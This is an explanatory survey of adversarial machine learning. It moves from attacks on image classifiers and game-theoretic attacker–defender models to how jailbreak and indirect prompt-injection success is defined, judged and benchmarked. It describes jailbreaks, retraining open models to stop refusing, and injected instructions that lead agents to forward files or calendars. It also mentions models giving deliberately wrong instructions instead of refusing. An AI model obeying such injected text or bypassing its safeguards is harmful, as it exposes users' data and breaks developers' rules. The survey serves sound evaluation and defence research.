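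The theorem assumes that the true labelling belongs to the class of permitted classifiers and stays the same between training and testing. If the best permitted classifier errs on up to 1% of inputs in both training and testing, no learner can guarantee that the error rate and the rejection rate are both below about 3.5%. The theorem also assumes that the learner can find the classifier with the fewest training errors, and that test inputs arrive in batches. A website that publishes pictures immediately could run the check once a day and remove pictures afterwards, but people would already have seen some of them.

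Goldwasser and colleagues tried a simplified version on eight handwritten letters. Their attacker found one misclassified image of each letter and submitted 3,000 copies of it, each with a single pixel slightly changed. SelectiveNet, an abstaining network that processes each image separately, had an error rate of 76.78%. That rate presumably covers only the copies, since SelectiveNet made almost no errors on ordinary letters. The simplified method trains a second classifier to tell training images from test images and abstains on those that clearly belong to the test set. With a suitable threshold, it made few errors and rarely abstained on ordinary letters. Thousands of near-identical copies are easy to detect, though, and an attacker who submitted many different misclassified images would be a harder test.

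### Image generators and the question of validity

Recent papers often use "unrestricted" in a narrower sense than the 2018 contest did. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021), attacks are content-preserving, meaning that the attacker makes large, visible changes to a given image without changing what people recognize in it. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) also requires that people not perceive the result as modified and, for simplicity, excludes pictures made from scratch.

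They tested six attacks on an adversarially trained ImageNet network. Three of the attacks change colours, and three use diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. A total of 346 people rated images from −2 (definitely modified) to 2 (definitely real). Unaltered images averaged between 0.59 and 1.03, depending on the experiment, and attacked ones between −1.69 and −0.52, so none of the attacks met the requirement. The attack that fooled the network most often, on 92% of images, also produced the images that looked least real. Automated quality scores ranked the attacks in almost the opposite order to people, which is a good reason not to rely on them.

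But these ratings measure whether people suspected an image had been modified, not whether its label was still correct. A picture of a lizard with garish red patches looks modified but still shows a lizard. One of the diffusion attacks produced new pictures that only vaguely resembled the originals, and participants were not asked to name what they saw. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) has the same problem in a smaller study. Eight people judged whether images were "original or modified", and they judged 19.0% of that attack's images to be original, compared with 91.5% of unaltered ones.

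The attack in *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues, 2026) adds a second, less prominent object to a picture of, say, a dog, and then alters the whole picture until a network gives the attacker's chosen label. For each of 5,400 pictures, three people picked the main subject from four labels, and the majority chose the original subject for all but two pictures.

In a third of these pictures, however, the added object belongs to the class that the attacker wants the network to report. If a picture shows a dog and a school bus, "school bus" is an incomplete answer but hardly a wrong one. The taskers of 2018 would have rejected the equivalent picture, a bird next to a bicycle. This matters most for the results on other networks. With one version of the attack, those networks ranked the chosen label among their five most likely for 52.13% of pictures when the added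 object belonged to that class, but for only 3.00% when it did not. The results on the attacked network are sounder, because two versions still succeeded on at least 95% of pictures when the added object belonged to a different class.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the original idea, because its pictures are not altered versions of existing images. Reznik and colleagues searched through the inputs of an image generator for pictures to which two robust ImageNet networks confidently give different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". Ten people then chose between the two labels for each of 1,008 pictures.

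The four networks agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of choices. An average of 50% follows from the design, because the two networks always disagree and each person's choice matches exactly one of them. But one network could have done much better than the others, and none did. A fairer comparison uses 17 robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Among these 17, networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree more closely with people.

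The participants could mark a choice as a guess, but they could not answer that a picture showed neither object. Even when all ten people agreed, each of the four networks matched them only about half the time. But ten people can agree that a strange shape looks more like a lion than a race car without any of them thinking it shows a lion. Asking the taskers' questions from 2018 would separate these pictures from the ones a classifier clearly got wrong.

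## Who moves first: classifier and attacker as players in a game

Attackers in the bird-or-bicycle contest study a finished defence before they submit anything. Rejectron reverses this order and decides where to abstain only after the attacker has submitted the whole batch. Researchers working on spam had modelled the order of moves years earlier.

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, gave the owner of a spam filter and the spammer separate payoffs. The owner gains 1 for each email that the filter sorts correctly, loses 1 for each spam message that gets through, and loses 10 for each legitimate email that the filter blocks. The spammer gains 20 for each delivered message and pays 1 for each word added to disguise it, so adding more than 20 words is never worthwhile. The two sides take turns:

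1. The owner trains an ordinary filter, which adds up how strongly each word indicates spam.
2. The spammer, who knows this filter, adds the cheapest set of innocent-looking words that gets each message through.
3. The owner, who knows how the spammer picks the words, builds a new filter. For each incoming message, it adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into that message.

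They tested this on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate emails from a linguistics mailing list. In a second version, the spammer could only replace words with synonyms.

| Filter | Spammer's move | Spam missed | Legitimate emails blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary | adds words | 481 | 2 |
| New | adds words | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary | uses synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| New | uses synonyms | 164 | 1 |

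The new filter also blocks fewer legitimate emails than the ordinary one. If a few extra words could get a message past the ordinary filter, a spammer would have added them, so a message without them is probably legitimate.

But the owner moved last here, because the spammer was still trying to fool the old filter. When Dalvi and colleagues let the game continue, with the spammer studying each new filter and the owner replying, the two sides never settled, and the owner's payoff alternated between two values. Words the spammer had added stopped looking innocent, so the spammer dropped them. Once they had disappeared from spam, they looked innocent again, and the spammer went back to using them.

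### Who commits and who replies

In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a choice, and the follower sees it and responds. The leader works out the follower's best response to each possible choice and picks the choice with the best outcome for itself. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, make the spam filter's owner the leader, because spammers can test their messages on a filter before sending them. They consider the reverse order odd. If a spammer disclosed the next campaign in advance, the owner would face only a simple training problem.

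In a simultaneous game, each player chooses without knowing the other's choice. The game is still simultaneous if the owner installed the filter last year, as long as the spammer knows nothing about it. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing only their own. Brückner and Scheffer warn that an owner can rely on it only if the spammer plays the equilibrium too, there is only one equilibrium, and the spammer has no information about the filter. A spammer who can probe the filter violates the last condition.

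In a repeated game, the players keep moving, as in the later rounds of Dalvi and colleagues' experiment. The researchers did not try to compute an equilibrium for the general game because there are far too many possible filters. With ten yes-or-no features, there are 1,024 different messages and 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, ways to divide them into spam and legitimate email.

The training objective of Mądry and colleagues describes a Stackelberg game:

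$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and L for the loss. The minimum is outside the maximum, so the defender fixes θ first, and the attacker then chooses a change δ for each image x, knowing θ. Robust accuracy has the same order of moves. If the attacker moved first, the maximum would be on the outside, and the defender could choose θ to suit the attack. The defender never does worse in that order and often does better.

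Defenders who alternate between the two steps can have the same problem as the spam filter. *Machine vs Machine* (2017) repeatedly generated adversarial examples and retrained the classifier on them. Each new attack or defence could be very effective against the one just before it, but not necessarily against earlier ones.

### Two classifiers and two attacks

A small example shows how much the order can matter. The defender has two classifiers and the attacker has two attacks. The table gives the defender's accuracy, which the attacker wants to minimize.

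| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 30% | 70% |
| Classifier 2 | 70% | 30% |

If the defender commits first, the attacker replies to classifier 1 with attack A and to classifier 2 with attack B, so the defender gets 30% either way. If the attacker commits first, the defender picks the better classifier for that attack and gets 70%.

No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. If the defender uses classifier 1 and the attacker uses attack A, the defender wants to switch to classifier 2. The attacker then wants to switch to attack B, which makes the defender want classifier 1 again, and so on.

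The defender can avoid this by tossing a fair coin for each image to choose the classifier and hiding the result. Each classifier is then used half the time, so average accuracy is 50% under either attack. The defender can even announce that the choice depends on a fair coin. An uneven mix is worse for the defender because, if classifier 1 is used 60% of the time, attack A lowers the average to 46%.

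The attacker can do the same by tossing a fair coin to choose between the two attacks, which limits the defender to 50% whichever classifier the defender uses. When both sides toss coins, neither can gain by changing strategy, so this is a mixed Nash equilibrium. The order of moves then doesn't matter, as long as both coin tosses stay hidden.

### Randomised defences and the hidden draw

In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved that games larger than small tables can also lack a fixed equilibrium. In their game, the attacker may move each input by a limited distance and incurs a small penalty for doing so, and no fixed classifier and fixed attack are best replies to each other. They also proved that for every fixed classifier, some random mix of it with a second classifier does better in the worst case.

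To build such a mix, they trained one network on adversarial examples and a second on images altered to fool the first. The system uses the first network 80% of the time and the second 20%. The attacker knew both networks and their probabilities, but not which one would process a given image. On CIFAR-10, the system's measured accuracy was 55% under L∞ changes of 8/255, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. On ordinary images, their accuracies were 80% and 83%, respectively.

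The 55% is probably too high. If the first network is as vulnerable as the single network in the comparison, which had the same kind of training, an attacker could ignore the second network and still reduce the mix's accuracy to at most 0.8 × 42% + 0.2 × 100%, or 53.6%. For L2 changes of 0.8, the same calculation gives at most 48%, but the measured accuracy was 53%. The attack on the mix therefore seems to have missed errors that a simpler attack would have found.

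Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, proved that the equality in the coin-tossing example holds generally. If both sides may randomise, the lowest risk the defender can guarantee by committing first equals the highest risk the attacker can guarantee by committing first. An exact equilibrium may not exist, but the players can get as close to one as they like. They also showed that an attacker who already knows the defender's probabilities gains nothing by randomising.

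Both papers assume that the attacker chooses the altered image before the defender draws a classifier. If h is the classifier drawn, the two possible orders compare as follows for one image:

$$\max_{\delta}\;\Pr_{h}\big(h(x+\delta)\neq y\big)\;\le\;\Pr_{h}\big(h(x+\delta)\neq y\ \text{for some permitted}\ \delta\big)$$

On the left, the attacker must choose one change that works against as many of the classifiers as possible. On the right, the attacker sees which classifier was drawn and can pick a different change for each. Averaged over all images, the right-hand side is the average risk of the individual classifiers, so the mix is no better than its best member. In the two-by-two example, the defender is back to 30%.

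The random draw can also lose much of its value even if the attacker never learns which classifier was drawn. An attacker who knows the classifiers and their probabilities can look for a change that works against both. Suppose they find an attack C that leaves each classifier with 35% accuracy. The mix then has 35% accuracy instead of 50%, only 5 points more than always using the same classifier.

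The EV-CSA game leaves out repeated attempts, which also weaken the mix of classifiers if the defender picks one at random each time. The defender could prevent this by keeping the same random pick for every image, but the attacker could then use queries to work out which classifier is in use.

The random draw can serve as a key in the sense of Kerckhoffs' principle, but a mix of two networks has only two possible keys. Sharad and colleagues suggest that a randomised defence that adaptive attacks can beat might still be enough when the attacker has to find the altered image in real time.

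### Reactive and proactive defence

A reactive defence adapts to attacks that have already appeared, while a proactive defence has to withstand attacks that nobody has used yet. Gilmer and colleagues take this distinction from Biggio, Fumera and Roli and use it to explain why some methods for detecting adversarial examples had looked successful.

Suppose a researcher uses PGD to alter thousands of images so that they fool a network, and then trains a detector to tell them from ordinary images. Because the attack does not depend on the detector, it always produces the same distribution of altered images. The researcher can collect as many samples as necessary, and the detector may become very good at recognising them. Once the detector is published, somebody designs a new attack to evade it. The new images come from a different distribution, on which the detector was not trained. Carlini and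 Wagner broke many published detectors this way.

The original experiments could be correct as tests of a reactive defence, but the researchers mistakenly presented the results as evidence about a proactive one. In terms of the two-by-two example, they measured 70% with the attacker committed first, and readers took it for the score of a defender who commits first. Gilmer and colleagues think that clearer rules could have prevented this cycle of defences and refutations. Fenaux and Kerschbaum, in *SoK*, credit them with treating the order of play as part of the problem, which brings the problem closer to a cryptographic security game.

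Reactive defence makes sense for a spam filter, whose owner can retrain it every day. Dai, Xiang and colleagues argue in *Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* that researchers should study this repeated game, because a single model is unlikely to withstand every future attack. They cite a benchmark covering a wide range of attacks, where the best defence had 3.3% accuracy against the worst one. The usual rules count a model's failure as a loss for the defender and don't cover what happens next.

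Their alternative, adversarial resilience, sets requirements for when a new attack appears. The model must keep its error low on ordinary images and on earlier attacks. Its error on the new attack may be higher, up to a limit, but the defender must then reduce it to the level for earlier attacks within a fixed time. In the hardest version, the defender learns about the new attack only from the altered inputs that arrive, without a description of how the attacker made them.

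The time limit can matter as much as the initial accuracy. Suppose people try to upload 1,000 banned pictures a day, and a new trick raises their success rate from 10% to 60%. If the owner takes two days to update the filter, an extra 1,000 pictures get through. If the owner takes two hours, about 42 do. Fast updates are little help against someone who needs to succeed only once, such as a thief with a stolen phone.

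The owner must also notice the attack. A spam filter's users complain about spam in their inboxes, but a banned picture may go unreported because its intended audience wanted to see it.

### Defences that adapt to each input

Some defences run partly after an input arrives. They may clean up the image before passing it to the network, or adjust the network's parameters or internal activations to suit the image. This seems to let the defender move second.

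However, the defender has still committed to the procedure that does the adapting. A white-box attacker knows this procedure and can plan for it, so the attacker still moves last. The procedure, including its adjustments, is just a more complicated classifier, unless it also involves a random draw that the attacker cannot see.

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defences*, tested nine such defences on CIFAR-10, all but one at the usual L∞ budget of 8/255. Every defence scored lower than its developers had reported. One fell from 69.71% to 33.7% and another from 51.02% to 3.7%. A third fell from 79.2% to 66.6%, the same score as the underlying network without the defence. Four of the nine reduced the accuracy of a network that was already robust.

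The defences also made classification between 2 and 518 times slower. A standard attack may fail only because it cannot handle the extra computation, which makes the defences harder to evaluate. Attackers who can study a published defence before attacking still often defeat it or lower its measured accuracy.

Rejectron is different because the attacker cannot take back the batch once Rejectron has seen it. A defence that processes one image at a time lacks this advantage, since the attacker can test each image first on a private copy of the defence.

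### An attacker who never sees the target

Attackers can also have to commit with little information. *Adversarial Example Games* (Bose, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who cannot inspect or query the target model. This attacker knows only what class of models the target belongs to, such as a family of neural networks, and has data similar to the target's training data.

They reverse the order in Mądry and colleagues' objective:

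$$\max_{g}\;\min_{f}\;\mathbb{E}\big[L(f(g(x,y,z)),\,y)\big]$$

Here g is a network that generates altered images within the usual distance limit, z is a random input that lets g vary them, and f is any classifier in the class. The attacker trains g together with a stand-in classifier that keeps learning to resist it. If the training succeeds, no classifier in the class can resist g much better than the stand-in does. In the two-by-two example, this attacker would choose between attacks A and B with equal probability, which guarantees that the defender gets no more than 50%.

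Bose and colleagues proved that the order of moves does not affect the outcome if the generator can produce any permitted change and the class of classifiers is convex, meaning that averaging two members always gives another member. Linear classifiers with fixed features form a convex class, as do all possible functions. The result is only a guide for neural networks with a fixed architecture, because they do not form a convex class.

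In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the attacks achieved an average relative improvement over earlier ones of 29.9% against undefended models and 47.2% against robust ones. The best results required making the stand-in accurate on ordinary images as well. Otherwise the attacker prepares for the most resistant model imaginable, while most real targets have been trained to do well on ordinary data.

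An attack that has to work against every model is usually weaker than one designed for a particular model. Pinot and colleagues proved that this gap always exists in their game if the defender doesn't randomise. Keeping a model secret therefore has some value, although it is hard to say how much remains once attackers start querying it.

### What it costs to disclose a defence

In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) measured the value of keeping secret whether a model has any defence against adversarial examples. The defender uses either a defended or an undefended model. The attacker designs altered images on a substitute model, which can also be defended or undefended, and submits them without first querying the defender's model. The game is simultaneous if the defender keeps the choice secret, and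 a Stackelberg game with the defender as leader if the defender discloses it.

One study ran nine attacks on a total of 181 models for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Attackers generally did best when their substitute model matched the target. On CIFAR-10, for example, defended models mislabelled 12.28% of unaltered images. The VNI-FGSM attack raised this rate to 15.68% with an undefended substitute and to 29.47% with a defended one. Earlier evaluations had used only undefended substitutes, which made defended models look safer than they were.

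These are the error rates for the same attack on ImageNet:

| Substitute | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

A defender who has to disclose a fixed choice should use a defended model. The attacker replies with a defended substitute, which gives an error rate of 36.41%. A defender who keeps the choice secret does best by using an undefended model 21.53% of the time. The error rate is then 36.07% whichever substitute the attacker uses, so disclosing a fixed choice raises the error rate by 0.34 percentage points.

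Disclosure left the defender worse off in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, the loss was zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can conflict with security. The effect is tiny, though, and the ImageNet figures average over only 17 defended targets, so a different selection of models could easily change them.

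Their rules also make disclosure look more harmful to the defender than it has to be. In the Stackelberg version, the defender can commit only to a fixed choice. A defender who published the policy ("an undefended model 21.53% of the time") but hid each draw would still get 36.07%, just as the defender in the two-by-two example can announce a fair coin without doing worse. The loss they measured therefore comes from revealing the draw or giving up randomisation.

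Following the recommended policy in practice would also be risky. An undefended model is attractive here partly because it makes fewer mistakes on unaltered images (24.22% against 28.34%) and partly because this attacker cannot send queries. Against an attacker who can, the undefended model could fail on nearly every image it receives.

### When the two sides want opposite things

Nearly all of these models are zero-sum games, in which every loss for the defender is an equal gain for the attacker. Spam filtering is not zero-sum. In Dalvi and colleagues' game, the filter's owner loses 10 when it blocks a legitimate email, but the spammer, who wants messages delivered, gains nothing. The game is closer to zero-sum when the attacker wants the filter to block a rival firm's email, or only wants to embarrass the owner.

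Brückner and Scheffer compared the two assumptions using four collections of email. They trained each filter on 400 old messages, tested it on later ones, and counted the periods in which one filter did significantly better than another. A filter designed for a spammer who wants messages delivered did better than one designed for a worst-case opponent in 48 periods and worse in 9. Compared with a filter based on simultaneous play, it did better in 16 periods and worse in 14. The assumption about the spammer's aims therefore mattered much more than the order of moves. But the senders of the stored email had never seen the filters, so the test could not show what a filter's owner loses when spammers study the filter and adapt to it.

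If the payoffs are not opposite, committing first can be an advantage. Suppose the owner can have people review suspicious messages. Review reduces the owner's payoff by 4 if there is a lot of spam and by 1 if there is none, while unreviewed spam reduces it by 3. The spammer gains 2 if the spam arrives and loses 1 if the reviewers stop it.

| | Spammer sends | Spammer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Review | owner −4, spammer −1 | owner −1, spammer 0 |
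| No review | owner −3, spammer +2 | owner 0, spammer 0 |

If the owner and the spammer move simultaneously, the owner is better off without review whatever the spammer does. The spammer knows this and sends spam, so the owner loses 3. If the owner instead visibly commits to review before the spammer moves, spamming becomes unprofitable and the owner loses only 1. The commitment has to be credible, because once the spammer has given up, the owner would prefer to stop reviewing.

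A min-max guarantee that no permitted change causes an error holds whatever the attacker wants. But the defender may give up accuracy to prevent errors that nobody would try to cause, such as a malware detector's false alarms.

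## Defining a successful attack on a language model

A guarantee that no permitted change to an input causes an error must specify which changes are permitted and what counts as an error. Both are hard to specify for a language model, which writes free text instead of choosing from a list of labels.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content its developer forbids, such as instructions for making explosives. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain why jailbreaks have no equivalent of the norm ball. An attack on an image classifier needs a limit on how much the image can change because the correct label depends on the image. If an attacker replaces a picture of a cat with one of a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" is correct. A language model's developer, however, forbids instructions for making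 explosives whatever the user typed, so the attacker has no original input to stay close to and can submit any input.

The attacker may also be able to change the model itself. Anyone with a copy of an image classifier can retrain it to give wrong answers, so this isn't an interesting attack. But retraining a published language model until it stops refusing is a real threat, because the attacker only wants the forbidden content and doesn't mind if the model gets worse at everything else.

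Without an input limit, some wins are trivial. A user who asks the model to repeat a harmful text gets a harmful output but learns nothing. Cryptographic games exclude such wins, and so does Villa and colleagues' game for AI systems, which applies a test to the record of the game to cancel them. For example, an adversary does not win by planting in the training data the claim that elephants can fly and then asking the model whether they can. Jailbreak research has no agreed test of this kind, and one would be hard to write because a user may supply half of a harmful text and the model the other half. Harmful knowledge can also be spread over several answers, none of which is harmful by itself.

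### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Rando and colleagues argue that security problems for language models are harder than the older ones in all three respects. The trivial wins are part of the first difficulty. The second arises because text is discrete and no formula defines harm, so an attack cannot simply follow the gradient of a loss. They also report that people find stronger attacks than automated searches do. That may be changing, since Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, call an automated attack the strongest against deployed filters.

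Schwinn and colleagues, who independently reached a similar diagnosis in 2025, point out that evaluators of language models also lack a way to check their tests. Evaluators of an image defence can remove the distance limit and see whether the attack then always succeeds. If it doesn't, the test is flawed. Attacks on language models have no such limit to remove, and automated ones often failed even against undefended models, so a low success rate may reflect either a robust model or a weak attack.

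Evaluation is also difficult because companies update their models without notice, so nobody can repeat an old test. Evaluators have to measure usefulness as well as safety, since a model that refuses every request is perfectly safe but useless. Usefulness is hard to measure because people use these models for almost anything.

Most studies also use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, which can make the test circular. If a developer filters answers with the same model that the evaluator uses as the judge, the filter blocks everything the judge would label harmful. The measured success rate is then 0%, even if many harmful answers that the model fails to detect get through.

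### Candidate winning conditions

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) separates the judge from the criterion it is supposed to apply. Its threat model for jailbreaks consists of a success criterion, a distribution of forbidden requests, and the conditions under which the attacker works. The criterion is an ideal, like the labelling oracle for images, and the judge only approximates it. A precise criterion can still be a bad one. For example, if an unsafe answer were defined as any answer that contains the word "hibiscus", a program could check the criterion perfectly, but it would have nothing to do with safety.

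Researchers have used or proposed several criteria, and each one miscounts something:

| The attack succeeds if | Wrongly counts | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| the model does not refuse | wrong or useless answers | answers that open with a refusal and then comply |
| a judge calls the answer harmful | convincing nonsense | harm that the judge does not recognise |
| the answer is correct and usable | material that anyone can find | wrong answers that still break the developer's rules |
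| the answer helps more than a search engine | answers that only seem to help, if nobody checks them | forbidden material that is easy to find |
| the model takes a specific forbidden action | the same action when it was legitimate | every harm not on the list |

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how useful a model's answers are after a jailbreak gets past its refusals. They trained models to refuse questions on harmless subjects with known answers, such as mathematics, and then applied eight jailbreaks. All eight got past the refusals in mathematics, but accuracy fell by up to 92%. A test that only checks for refusals would have counted the wrong answers as successful attacks.

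More capable models lose much less performance when jailbroken. Zhu and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks on five benchmarks, most of them about biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its benchmark performance on average, but Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost only 7.7%. Losses were larger on tasks that needed more reasoning. The questions were multiple-choice, though, and picking the right option is easier than writing a complete procedure.

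*Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) counts a jailbreak as successful only if the answer is relevant, factually correct, in a workable order and complete enough to use. The paper's software splits an answer into steps and checks each one against web searches. On three of four public benchmarks, it rejected between 22.1% and 51.0% of a sample of answers that had counted as successful jailbreaks.

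One test used 154 answers in which models gave deliberately wrong instructions instead of refusing. Five existing judging methods accepted between 57.1% and 95.5% of these as successful jailbreaks. The new method accepted 42.2%, although nobody checked that every answer was wrong. Another test rearranged the steps of ordinary how-to articles so that the procedures could no longer work. Three of the five existing methods changed their verdict on at most 16.9% of the articles they had accepted in the original order.

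A strict criterion does not count an attack as successful if the model complies but gives faulty instructions, even though the model has broken its developer's rules and a better model with the same weakness might give correct ones. Wu and colleagues accept this limitation and present their criterion as an addition to refusal tests.

Comparing the model with a search engine is a way to judge what the attacker gains by using the model. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) selected the 510 forbidden behaviours in *HarmBench* so that a significant part of them would be hard to accomplish with a search engine. One request is to identify the make and model of a lock in a photograph and explain how to open it. Articles about picking locks are easy to find, but they don't identify the lock in the photograph. However, HarmBench uses the comparison to choose requests, not to score answers, so a useless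 reply about the lock can still count as a success if the judge accepts it. The comparison also depends on what people can already find, which changes over time and differs between a novice and an expert.

Requests to reproduce copyrighted text are easier to score because no one has to judge whether the output is harmful. HarmBench compares fingerprints of the output with fingerprints of the original text.

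### Errors in the count

The requests used to test a model may be badly chosen. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly forbidden requests from an earlier study, in which models had answered between 31% and 52% of them without any jailbreak. One was for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed.

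The number of attempts matters as much. Another study reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival, but it used the best of 392 answers for its own method and a single answer for the rival. If each answer has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 succeeds 98% of the time. Both ways of counting can be legitimate because only some attackers can retry, but the two percentages measure different things.

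Judges add errors that do not cancel out. If α is the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts, then on average

$$\text{measured success rate}=t\,\alpha+f\,(1-\alpha)$$

A judge's mistakes can make one model look less safe than another, even when attacks succeed equally often on both and the judge is equally accurate on both. For example, attacks might succeed on 50% of requests to each model, with a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. If the judge counts 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed ones as successes on the first model, the measured success rate is 46%. If it counts 90% and 30% on the second, the measured rate is 60%.

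Judges often differ in how many attacks they count as successful. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared judges with human majority votes on 596 answers. A classifier trained for the task detected 97.4% of the harmful answers, but 16.5% of the answers it flagged were harmless. Three general chat models detected between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers. For every 100 harmful answers, the classifier would flag about 117 answers as successful attacks, and the least sensitive chat model would flag about seven.

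*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports an audit with 6,642 human labels, in which four automated judges did little better than guessing on a sample balanced between harmful and harmless answers. That sample was unusually hard, because people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already called harmful. The result still matters for attacks that generate many answers and keep whatever a judge flags, because they also keep the answers it flags wrongly. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

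Human labellers also need a definition of a successful attack. The labellers in that audit counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work. Wu and colleagues would call the same answers failed attacks, so no judge can agree with both on such answers.

### Simpler objectives and the case against them

Schwinn and colleagues think that researchers are trying to measure alignment and robustness at the same time. Alignment is whether the model was trained to behave as intended, and robustness is whether an attacker can change that behaviour. For example, some models were never trained to avoid reproducing copyrighted text. A benchmark that tests for this records a failure of robustness even though no attack was needed.

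They recommend adding simpler objectives to the realistic ones and testing them on public models that do not change. One is to get a model to use slurs, which are much easier to detect than harm in general. Another is to extract a key from a model trained to withhold it unless given a particular hidden input. Because a successful input is known to exist, an attack that finds none must have missed it, whereas a failed attack in an ordinary jailbreak test could mean that there was none to find.

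The hibiscus example shows the risk in such objectives, since a model could never reveal its key and still explain how to make a weapon. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that simplified tests can create a false sense of security, and that people have defeated models with simple rewordings that automated attacks had missed. Simplified problems may also become obsolete as models improve.

Rando and colleagues discuss four objections to their own pessimism. The first is that the field has finally turned from toy problems to real security. They agree that demonstrating a real vulnerability is valuable even when nobody can define harm exactly, but they recommend well-defined subproblems for research aimed at scientific understanding. A toy problem for jailbreaks might limit the attacker to an opening text of fixed length. Withstanding this attacker, like norm robustness, would be necessary but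 not sufficient for security. This limit would avoid one fault of the 8/255 budget, because if the developer forbids an answer in every context, no opening text makes it acceptable.

The second objection is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks because the model only has to avoid certain outputs. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can be expressed in countless ways. The third is that several layers of protection may make failures rare enough. They accept that layers help, but warn that keeping them secret prevents outsiders from testing the whole system. The last objection is that newer models are harder to attack. They think this is mostly progress against average attacks, not the worst ones.

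A developer can also define a successful attack by the exact condition for winning a contest. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for one prompt that gets the model to answer all five questions in a fixed set on biological safety, from a new chat and without triggering moderation. OpenAI (2026) later made this a continuing private programme and doubled the reward. The condition is clear except for what counts as a good enough answer. But a real attacker may need only one answer and can use a different prompt for each question, so the model could still help that attacker even if nobody wins the prize.

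### Exact conditions for prompt injection

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who plants instructions in a web page, email or document, and the model follows them when it reads that content for the user. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) draws this distinction and classifies jailbreaks as a type of direct prompt injection.

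The targets are often agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email. If the user asks for a summary of a message and the agent forwards private files to a stranger, the log of its actions contains the forwarding, and a program can check for it without judging any prose. But realistic test environments take a lot of work to build, and, as in a jailbreak, the attacker's text is unlimited.

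*DataSentinel* (2025) defines success as the application performing the attacker's task instead of the user's, for example printing a web address chosen by the attacker instead of summarising a page. *AgentSecBench* (2026) turns this into a security game. The challenger draws a random marker, the adversary inserts a request for the marker into a document, and the adversary wins if the marker appears in the model's output. With a marker of 128 random bits, an accidental win is practically impossible. But a longer marker does not make the model harder to attack, so marker length is not a security parameter in the cryptographic sense. The adversary also wins if the model quotes the marker while warning the user about the injected text.

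*SecPO* (2026) describes an ideal model that responds to an injected input exactly as it would without the injection. The clean input is again the starting point for comparison, much as in the prediction-change definition for classifiers. This definition has a similar weakness, because a bad response to the clean input becomes the standard. A model that warns the user about the injection also departs from the ideal.

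Whether an agent's action is a security breach depends on the context. "Delete file 13" is a normal command from a user who is tidying up, but an attack if it comes from a web page that the agent was reading for another purpose. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines an indirect prompt injection as a case where the agent follows an instruction from an unauthorised source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. Checking both conditions requires knowing which input caused the action and what the user wanted. Siu and colleagues assume oracles that supply this information, and concede that perfect versions may not exist. An exact test is easier when the evaluator has written the user's task and can list the forbidden actions beforehand.

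*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) avoids such a list by comparing two agents. Both follow the same plan, which is fixed before either reads any untrusted text, and the same monitor controls their tools. The reference agent's model never obeys untrusted text, while the other agent's model may. The second agent is secure if whatever an attacker can learn from it about the user's private data could also be learned from the reference agent.

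For example, an assistant might send the user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. If an attacker writes "send your calendar" instead and the assistant obeys, this is not a breach under Dongol's definition, because a genuine meeting request would have revealed the same calendar. It is a breach if the attacker also gets a password reset code, since the reference agent never sends that code. A stricter rule, that nothing the attacker receives may depend on private data, would reject the assistant even when it works as intended. The reference agent's behavior is therefore the baseline for judging an attack, just as random guessing is the baseline in IND-CPA.

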